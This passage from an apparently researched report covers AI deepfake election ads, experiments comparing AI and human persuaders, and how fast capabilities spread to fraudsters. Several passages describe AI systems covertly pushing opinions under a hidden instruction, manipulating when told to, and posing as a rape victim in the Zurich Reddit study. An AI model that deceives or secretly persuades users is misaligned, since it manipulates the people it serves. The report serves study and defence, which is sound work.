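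In another respect, the total overstates the problem. It includes everything spent on showing an ad, even if AI made only part of it, and many of the ads were plainly jokes. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads that show Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator, which nobody would mistake for news footage.

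Other ads were closer to what people had feared in 2018. Citizens for Sanity made a series about James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. One ad shows a lifelike Talarico, in a scene that never took place, thanking someone for making him "reckon with my whiteness, my masculinity". *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a poll in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

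Most of the ads carried no AI disclaimer. In early September, 31% had one, but those ads accounted for only 22% of the spending. By October the share of ads with one had dropped to 27%. The true share is probably lower, because Wesleyan's researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers.

### Whether voters were moved

There is little evidence about the effect of these ads. Pratt and Hilton both lost, but that shows little, because nobody knows how they would have done without the ads, and candidates who are behind may be the most willing to try something unusual. FiftyPlusOne speculates in *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* that Pratt's videos appealed less to voters than to online influencers who already liked him. If so, the ads may have brought in money and attention even though they won few votes.

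*Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) covers research in which consumers tended to prefer ads made by people. This evidence is also indirect, because someone can dislike an attack ad and still remember the accusation in it.

A proper test would show an AI ad to a random group of voters and compare them with a group who had not seen it. The difficulty is the number of people it would take. Suppose voters are evenly split and the ad raises a candidate's share by half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

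2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.005² ≈ 157,000 people

Researchers can manage with fewer participants if they know beforehand how each person intended to vote, but most studies are far smaller than this. Half a point can matter a great deal, as in Georgia in 2020, where Biden beat Trump by about a quarter of a point. So a small study that finds no effect can rule out a large shift in opinion, but not a smaller one that could still decide a close race.

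Deepfakes can also do harm without changing how people vote. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School worries more that people will dismiss real material than that they will believe fakes. Something like this happened in Gabon in January 2019, when soldiers attempted a coup after a video of President Ali Bongo that they believed was fake, but that he later confirmed was real. An experiment that measures only how people vote would miss this kind of harm.

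### Wrong, early or averted

This record can be read as evidence that the warnings were wrong. The 2018, 2020 and 2024 elections passed without the predicted disaster, and people who wanted to deceive voters found that ordinary editing was enough.

The other interpretation is that the warnings were early. In 2019, Price imagined a deepfake appearing two or three days before an election. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia voted, a faked recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the result. The Biden robocall followed four months later, and by October 2026 Axios was reporting that "the warnings about deepfakes are coming true" (quoted in Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True*, 2026).

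The second reading fits the evidence on use. The 2018 warnings came about eight years before many American voters saw deepfakes in campaign ads. The warnings were less accurate about who would use them. Most people had expected an anonymous forger or a foreign government, but many of the 2026 ads came from candidates and political groups that bought airtime openly. A filter that looks for covert fakes does little about an ad that a campaign pays a television station to broadcast.

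The first reading is still better supported on the question of effect. Eight years after Crootof's bet, there is no good evidence that a deepfake has changed the result of an election, though the studies so far could easily have missed a small effect in a close race.

It is harder to judge how much the defences achieved. Meneses's argument is plausible for 2020, when platforms were under great pressure and good fakes were difficult to make, but it looks weaker for later years. Thirty states required some kind of disclaimer by October 2026, more than in 2024, yet AI ads multiplied. Better tools and less fear of backlash seem to have mattered more than the new rules, although most of the rules require a label and don't forbid the ad.

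Better evidence could separate these explanations, because each of them predicts something different.

| Evidence | If the warnings were wrong | If they were early | If defences worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' records of uploads they blocked | Few attempts in any year | Few attempts at first, then more as tools improved | Many attempts, mostly blocked |
| Interviews with campaign staff and propagandists | They saw no advantage in deepfakes | They wanted deepfakes but could not make good ones | They feared exposure or punishment |
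| Comparison of states with strict and weak rules | Little use in either | Use rises in both | Less use where rules are strict |
| Large randomised tests of realistic fakes | No effect, even from the best fakes | The effect grows as fakes improve | The effect shrinks when viewers see a label or a correction |

The comparison between states is probably the easiest to make now, since Wesleyan found AI ads in 34 of them and their rules vary widely. Researchers would have to account for close races attracting more advertising of every kind. The platforms' records would be more informative about 2020, because they could show whether the filters stopped many deepfakes or hardly anyone tried to post one.

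## Experiments on how persuasive AI is

In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. It gives no date or probability, so the prediction can't be given a Brier score. Checking the order it predicts would require someone to decide when AI reached each of the two levels.

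Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for an opinion, having a chatbot or a human argue with them, and asking again. Whether the chatbot's result counts as superhuman depends on which humans it has to beat. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, sets the standard at clearly outdoing people like Bill Clinton in conversation and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. Researchers can't recruit a comparison group like that, so a more practical test is whether AI beats skilled persuaders who have had time to prepare and good reason to try.

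### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The persuader was either a person or one of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and participants did not know which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

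The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 and about £8 per conversation; 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
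| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour and the same prizes; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes and about £8.50 per conversation; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | The same pay and prizes, and about £10 per conversation; 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

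All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They had also picked the ten issues they expected to argue best. AI still led the human persuaders on every issue. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a score for each of 275 people, and the highest was 4 points below AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

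The coaching was thorough. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written instead. They came back making 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved by only one point, which could be chance. (The 4.6-point lead in the table uses AI's average over three experiments. Against the AI in their own experiment, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1.)

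### Why AI won

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. AI produced 294 words in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a message of that length would take

(294 / 54) × 95 seconds ≈ 517 seconds

or nearly nine minutes, more than half the length of a typical conversation.

To see whether this explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to about 50 words per message and made them wait about 92 seconds before replying. These models were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points.

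The extra words seem to have helped because they contained facts, or what looked like facts. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people's views changed. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no clear difference.

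The evidence on speed and length is strong, because researchers randomly chose which participants talked to a slowed-down model. The evidence on the number of claims is weaker, because nobody varied that number while keeping message length fixed. The chat software may also have made the human persuaders less effective. It blocked copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human group, and it stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign whose staff paste from a library of prepared arguments might come closer to matching AI's persuasiveness than the debaters did.

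The most troubling result for anyone worried about manipulation is that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were also hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Someone who invents facts therefore loses little by it and can always invent more. Although the experiments measured persuasion, this finding applies just as well to fraud.

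Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes another possible advantage. Participants debated a matter of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants who their partner was, so a persuader that is openly an AI might do even better than theirs did. But it is unclear whether people would give up as easily on a political question they care about.

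### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment involved real money, because people lose nothing by changing an answer on a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, over three times as much.

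Linch fairly objects that people may decide differently about larger sums. Giving away 20 pence of unexpected money doesn't show that a chatbot could persuade someone to make a monthly payment, let alone give up their savings. The canvassers also had to approach strangers by text, without the voice and presence that people usually bring to fundraising.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants from the policy experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. Most of AI's advantage therefore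 helps only someone who needs a decision soon, such as a vote next week or a bank transfer today.

### When AI overtook people

Earlier studies give a rough date for AI's ability to persuade people. A December 2023 meta-analysis pooled 121 randomised trials and found AI about as good as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). Two years later, Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies of language models from 2023 to 2025 and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that the results of these seven studies varied enormously. Most of the variation depended on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

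A 2025 study in Nature suggested that conversation made a large difference. Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that these conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video adverts do, and Tadepalli says the effect was several times as large. Facts and evidence again seem to have accounted for much of the effect, which shrank when the researchers told the AI to avoid factual claims, according to Lukasz Olejnik's blog. But adverts are easier to outperform because viewers can ignore them, so the study doesn't show that AI had become more persuasive than human canvassers by then.

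The typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments took place around November 2025. AI could therefore out-argue elite debaters in a text chat by about then, and perhaps earlier, since nobody had run the same test on older models. A month later, Hölbling and colleagues reported that AI and people were equally persuasive on average. That average was correct for the older systems it covered, but anyone who relied on it in December 2025 would have missed that AI had already surpassed debating champions.

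The public learned of the debaters' defeat in June 2026, about seven months after it happened. The winners included models that anyone could already use, so there was no adaptation buffer between the first demonstration and wide availability. Altman's post gave about two years' warning.

On this narrow test, Altman also seems to have the order right so far, because AI was not superhuman in general in November 2025. On a broader test, the order could still be reversed. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) again compares AI with the most persuasive people in history, and current AI falls well short of them. After new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch thought superhuman persuasion was somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research.

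### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about policy, the model used fear, guilt and similar cues much more often if it was instructed to manipulate, but it was no more effective. Akbulut and colleagues also tested the model on money and health, and the results differed considerably.

In the financial test, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in pounds or rupees, between a safe fund and a risky one. The model secretly favoured one fund, and afterwards people could stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health test, they chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects, and could give up part of their pay for a trial supply. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. Without instructions to manipulate, it was less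 likely than a set of information cards to strengthen people's existing preference for one supplement.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made Gemini more repetitive when discussing health, and participants did rate it as more repetitive on that topic. The cards were also unusually persuasive in this test, perhaps because they looked like focus group reviews. A model's score in such an experiment depends partly on the quality of what it is compared with.

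Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to act on policy and health questions, for example by signing a petition, even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less often. A developer that tests a model only on British and American volunteers could easily misjudge its effect elsewhere.

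The instruction to manipulate did make the model better at strengthening people's existing preference for a fund and at reversing their preference for a supplement. In the policy conversations, people changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may, for example, appeal to fear because someone is already resisting.

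A developer who counts manipulative phrases in transcripts therefore learns how often a model tries to manipulate, but not how often it succeeds. Both figures are useful, because a rise in attempts is a reason to fix the model even if the attempts fail, and a safety test that checks only for crude tactics would miss a model that misleads people with a calm list of false claims.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

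In all these experiments, the persuader had an audience because participants had agreed to discuss a set topic and were paid to do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes while it quietly pushes a political opinion.

They built a service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 answered by default, and users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks, once people had got used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

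- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without that instruction.
- The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The secret instruction allowed the chatbot one or two sentences on basic income per conversation, and only where they fitted naturally. Velez and colleagues chose the topic to make the chatbot's task easier, because few Americans have firm views on it and it can come up whenever people talk about jobs or money. For eight weeks from August 2026, participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

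| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread, and 0.034 standard deviations is very little. The hidden effect was only just statistically significant, and the change of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

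The models were able to persuade people about basic income. In a test before the launch, a single open conversation on the subject moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Velez and colleagues think the chatbot's influence after the launch was limited by how seldom the subject came up and how little the chatbot could say about it. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations.

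Their figures allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its effect on them was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is twice the overall figure but still only a fifth of 0.36. Rarity therefore explains a factor of two, and something else explains a factor of five. Velez and colleagues think that a passing remark is simply much weaker than a sustained argument. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many of its remarks, yet they changed their minds no more than others did.

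Timing may explain part of the remaining difference. People were surveyed immediately after the open conversation, but weeks after many of the hidden remarks. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to make the argument within a day of the survey, the estimated effect of hearing it was about 0.14, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of an open conversation disappears within months. Velez and colleagues had planned a later survey that could have shown how much of the 0.36 lasted, but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small. The lasting difference between the two methods is probably less than tenfold.

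People in the first group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. They didn't use it any less, but they had a financial reason to keep using it. A company that tried this on paying customers might lose some of them, and if it told the chatbot to argue harder, more people would notice the persuasion.

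The experiment also bears on a fear that Altman described in October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He said that if the whole world talks to one model, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. Tyler Cowen, the economist interviewing him, replied that as a professor he found people hard to persuade. Cowen's view held up well in the experiment, which covered one policy over eight weeks. Nobody has yet tested a slight bias across hundreds of topics over several years, which is closer to Altman's concern.

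### The dispute over real-world effects

Tadepalli concludes from the available evidence that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to the outside world. The best argument for this is about attention. Volunteers give theirs freely, and people willing to discuss a policy with a stranger for money may not feel strongly about it. Elsewhere, people ignore messages from strangers. One campaign in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it contacted replied. Suppose each of them moved by 12.9 points, AI's average effect in the policy experiments. The average shift among everyone the campaign contacted would be

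0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.22 points

on a 100-point scale, most of which would fade within months.

Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is less convincing. Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and then did worse than the polls had predicted, but polls can be wrong for many reasons, and watching an advert is very different from arguing with a chatbot. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert propaganda campaigns that used its models, in which none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads. But that report dates from 2024 and could include only campaigns that OpenAI had caught.

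Simon, who was already doubting warnings about AI and elections in 2023, calls persuasiveness the easy part. He says getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Cost estimates support this. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a campaign would pay $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. These figures include the cost of reaching people. Running a chatbot costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 probably goes towards reaching voters.

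Linch also trusts real-world evidence more than the experiments, and ranks today's AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. One reason is that programmers adopted language models very quickly once the models became good at programming, but people in jobs that depend on persuasion have taken them up no faster than other office workers. If AI outperformed professionals at most of these jobs, employers would presumably have noticed.

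But Linch thinks experiments may also underestimate AI, because ethical rules stop researchers from letting it lie. Researchers in Zurich did let GPT-4o lie when they secretly had it post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. Its accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. They ranked at about the 98th percentile of users, whereas OpenAI's test, in which contractors rated written arguments, had put the same model at about the 78th. This is a good reason to think a dishonest model could be more persuasive than an honest one. It doesn't address Simon's point, however, because users of that forum have already agreed to listen.

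Simon and Linch disagree mainly about how long AI's current limits will last. Simon expects the obstacles to limit AI "for the foreseeable future", while Linch thinks that AI could well surpass the best human persuaders soon. They disagree partly because Simon treats attention as something a persuader needs before starting, whereas Linch counts attracting attention, building relationships and starting movements as persuasive skills that AI might learn. The evidence so far favours Simon's account of 2026, because Velez and colleagues' chatbot changed few minds even though its models were highly persuasive when people sat down to discuss the subject. This result can't settle whether future models will get better at finding an audience, since Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to wait for an opening.

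### An ability in search of an audience

If AI becomes persuasive before it reaches an audience, defenders have more time than the date the capability arrives suggests, but how much more depends on who is attacking. A political campaign needs to persuade many people and keep them persuaded until they vote. For campaigns, the persuasive ability AI had in late 2025 has not yet led to exposure on a scale that researchers can detect.

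A fraudster needs to persuade far fewer people than a political campaign does. Of the voters who replied to the midterm campaign's chatbot, 10% to 20% talked to it for an hour or more. If 100,000 people received such messages, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would talk for at least an hour. That is a poor result for a candidate, but it could be enough for a criminal to make a living. Even if the persuasion fades, victims have lost their money by the time they change their minds. The weak results in politics are therefore little reassurance for banks.

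Companies that run chatbots already have an audience, but their users seldom talk about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. AI companions, whose use the LEAP experts expected to grow, differ because their users return every day to talk about personal matters. A companion could have both the attention and the opportunities to persuade that the experimental chatbot lacked.

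Defenders would get more warning of any of this by measuring how many people reply to automated messages, how long they keep talking when they aren't paid to, and how often a chatbot raises a subject that its users did not. Another contest between AI and debaters would give them little warning. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how much persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, and suggest that outside auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions to detect changes in its politics. Auditors could start now with the models people already use.

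## How fast capabilities spread and misuse follows

The AI persuaders that beat debating champions in 2025 included models already sold to the public, so defenders had no time to prepare between the demonstration and wide availability. Other capabilities have stayed with a few developers for months or years before spreading. Toner calls that period the adaptation buffer, and its length depends on how quickly a capability becomes cheap or free to copy.

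### Toner's case for using the buffer

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to permanently keep AI that could be misused away from criminals and terrorists. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts that the danger is real but expects an indefinite ban to fail.

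Capabilities spread because they get cheaper to reproduce. The best model at any moment takes a vast computing cluster to train, so a government can keep track of who is building one. But once one model can do something, the cost of making another that can do it falls steeply. Toner says a task that first requires a world-class cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

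Toner had hacking and biological weapons in mind, but the argument applies at least as well to most manipulation tactics. A cloned voice that convinces a frightened relative today will probably still convince one next year, however much the best cloned voices improve.

Toner would therefore treat the time before a capability spreads as a deadline for defensive work, and lengthen it where possible. Developers can keep new models private for a while. Researchers can forecast specific capabilities more clearly, so that work starts sooner. (Toner counts the buffer from a clear forecast. Counted from the first demonstration, the buffer stays the same and the better forecast adds to lead time.)

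Toner admits that the buffer may be too short for the preparation needed. A new technique could also suddenly make models people have already downloaded more dangerous, leaving no buffer at all. Road safety is an encouraging precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* credits seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving with the fall in road deaths that began around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Adaptation clearly worked, but cars had been common for decades by then, and a similar delay in protecting people from AI fraud would be a poor result.

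### Why capabilities get cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the fall in costs with a simple model. A developer spends an amount *i* on computing. The function *f*ₕ gives the number of operations that money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance a model reaches with that many operations:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

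Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every 24 months, and algorithms for recognising images halved the computing they needed about every nine. If both trends hold, the cost of a given level of performance halves every

1 / (1/24 + 1/9) ≈ 6.5 months

which makes it about 160 times cheaper after four years. The record for one image-recognition task is close to that. Training a program to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of more than 200 times. Language models may follow a different rate, but at this one a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $8 million two years later.

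Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because it gives more people access to a given ability. The same improvements also have a performance effect, since a developer with a large budget can now build more capable models than before. Leading companies therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and stay ahead even as older abilities spread. They have also increased their spending faster than others and stopped publishing their best algorithms. In principle, defenders who use the leaders' models could stay ahead of attackers who use older ones.

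Leading developers lose their advantage when an ability reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would add little. Phone calls with cloned voices may already be close to the ceiling, because a voice that fools the listener gains little from further improvement. Persuasion in long conversations may have more room to improve, so leading developers could keep their advantage there for longer.

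Even a large advantage might be hard to use in defence because, as Pilz and colleagues note, protecting people from AI manipulation may require monitoring their private communications. A company can scan its own software for flaws without reading anyone's messages, but a program that detects phone fraud has to monitor the whole call.

Attackers can also get a capability faster than by training a model themselves. They can pay to use someone else's model, though its owner can then watch for misuse and close the account. They can steal the model's weights. Or a developer can publish the weights, which spreads the capability at once and can't be undone.

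### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a benchmark index and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar estimates, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the cybersecurity estimate. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* combines results from 17 benchmarks.

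| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Not given | Various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

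Some of the variation comes from timing, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released. The best open-weight model in December, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. Developers can train models, deliberately or not, on public test questions, which probably inflates open models' scores on those benchmarks. The lag also varies by skill. On general ability it was about three months in December, but in October the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored between closed models from March and April.

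All these figures describe the best open and closed models that the testers could use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the time since the first demonstration longer than the published lag.

None of these figures measures manipulation, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. The nearest thing to a comparison for persuasion comes from a test that Velez and colleagues ran before their eight-week experiment. In it, DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, had about two-thirds of the effect of the closed Claude Sonnet 5. Converting that gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first did as well as DeepSeek on the same test. Two-thirds of the effect could still be enough for a fraudster.

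An open model is also more useful to a criminal than a closed model with a similar score. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a safety organisation's evaluation. The developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards later or ban a user, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

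If the buffer lasts three to ten months, it is too short for most defences. A bank that needs 30 months to change its payment checks, and starts on the day of the first demonstration, would still need another 20 to 27 months when the capability became widely available. Whether customers go unprotected for that long depends on how soon criminals start using the capability.

### Voice, image and video generators

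Running estimates of this kind are hard to find for the systems that make fake media, but release dates give a rough substitute.

OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and at first let only selected people use it. Stability AI published the weights of a rival, Stable Diffusion, 138 days later. OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, on 15 February 2024, and the Chinese company Tencent published the weights of HunyuanVideo 292 days later, on 3 December. OpenAI opened Sora to the public six days after that.

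Voice cloning spread faster. On 5 January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. Microsoft withheld it, citing the risk of misuse, but ElevenLabs opened its own voice tool to the public 18 days after VALL-E was described.

These pairs suggest that the buffer for fake media has ranged from a few weeks to most of a year, and that one company's decision to hold back a system had little effect once others were close to matching it. The comparisons are inexact because nobody tested the systems in each pair the same way, and the later system was not necessarily as good as the earlier one.

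### Four tactics from demonstration to misuse

The next table tracks four tactics from their first public demonstration to evidence of large-scale use. The figures in brackets are months since the demonstration.

| Tactic | First demonstration | Easy public tool | First documented misuse | Evidence of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | November 2016 | January 2018 (14) | December 2017 (13) | September 2019 (34) |
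| Voice cloning | April 2017 | January 2023 (69) | March 2019 (23) | Between 2023 and 2025 (69 or more) |
| Live video impersonation | March 2016 | April 2020 (49) | June 2022 (75) | October 2024 (103) |
| Realistic text-to-video | February 2024 | June 2024 (4) | June 2025 (16) | June 2025 (16) |

The starting point for sexual deepfakes is a paper by Iryna Korshunova and colleagues on fast face-swapping in still pictures. Thirteen months later, Samantha Cole reported for Motherboard that a Reddit user was putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. By September 2019, the security company Deeptrace had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic.

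There is less evidence on live video. In June 2022 the FBI warned of complaints about people using deepfakes in remote job interviews. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about $46 million, partly through video calls with altered faces. That case shows organised use by one gang but is little help in estimating how many people have encountered the tactic.

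For text-to-video, the BBC's fact-checking team found in June 2025 that the three most-viewed fake videos of the Israel-Iran war had over 100 million views combined. People had been able to use such tools for a year by then, so they had probably misused them earlier.

Criminals misused voice cloning almost four years before an easy tool for it existed, and sexual deepfakes appeared a month before there was an easy tool for making them. A skilled or well-funded attacker can act as soon as the research is public, but large-scale exposure usually requires software that anyone can operate.

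The text-to-video row seems to show the whole process speeding up, but the choice of starting date is partly a matter of judgment. Counting from September 2022, when Meta showed a cruder video generator, the public tool took 21 months, and large-scale exposure and the first documented misuse each took 33. The public tool and large-scale exposure still came faster than for voices and live video, but the first documented misuse came later than it did for voices. Four tactics are also too few to establish a trend, and they are on the list because people misused them, so it omits any tactic that was demonstrated but never taken up.

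Compared with the bank's 30 months, the table is more encouraging than the lag of open-weight models. Work that took that long and began at the research demonstration would have finished before large-scale exposure to three of the tactics, but 14 months after large-scale exposure to text-to-video. It would also have finished too late for the first victims of sexual deepfakes and voice cloning. Defenders had enough time to protect most people from the older tactics, so the main problem was that few of them treated a research demonstration as a reason to start.

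Exposure can also jump long after a tactic has become common. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The underlying ability was years old, but now millions of people could use it without leaving a site they already visited.

### The Arup fraud

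The best-known case of impersonation by video took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected fraud at first, but then joined a video conference with convincing fakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. CNN reported in February 2024 that the employee sent HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

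Arup had almost eight years of warning, counting from the 2016 demonstration of live face animation, but the criminals may not have needed that technology. Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public footage and added cloned voices, so the fake colleagues probably had little real conversation with the victim. The table therefore uses other cases to date live impersonation.

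The 2019 voice scam may not have needed live imitation either. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, later told the World Economic Forum that he had tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software, and that it took about 45 minutes. By then, access to the technology no longer limited who could attempt such a fraud.

### What recorded losses show

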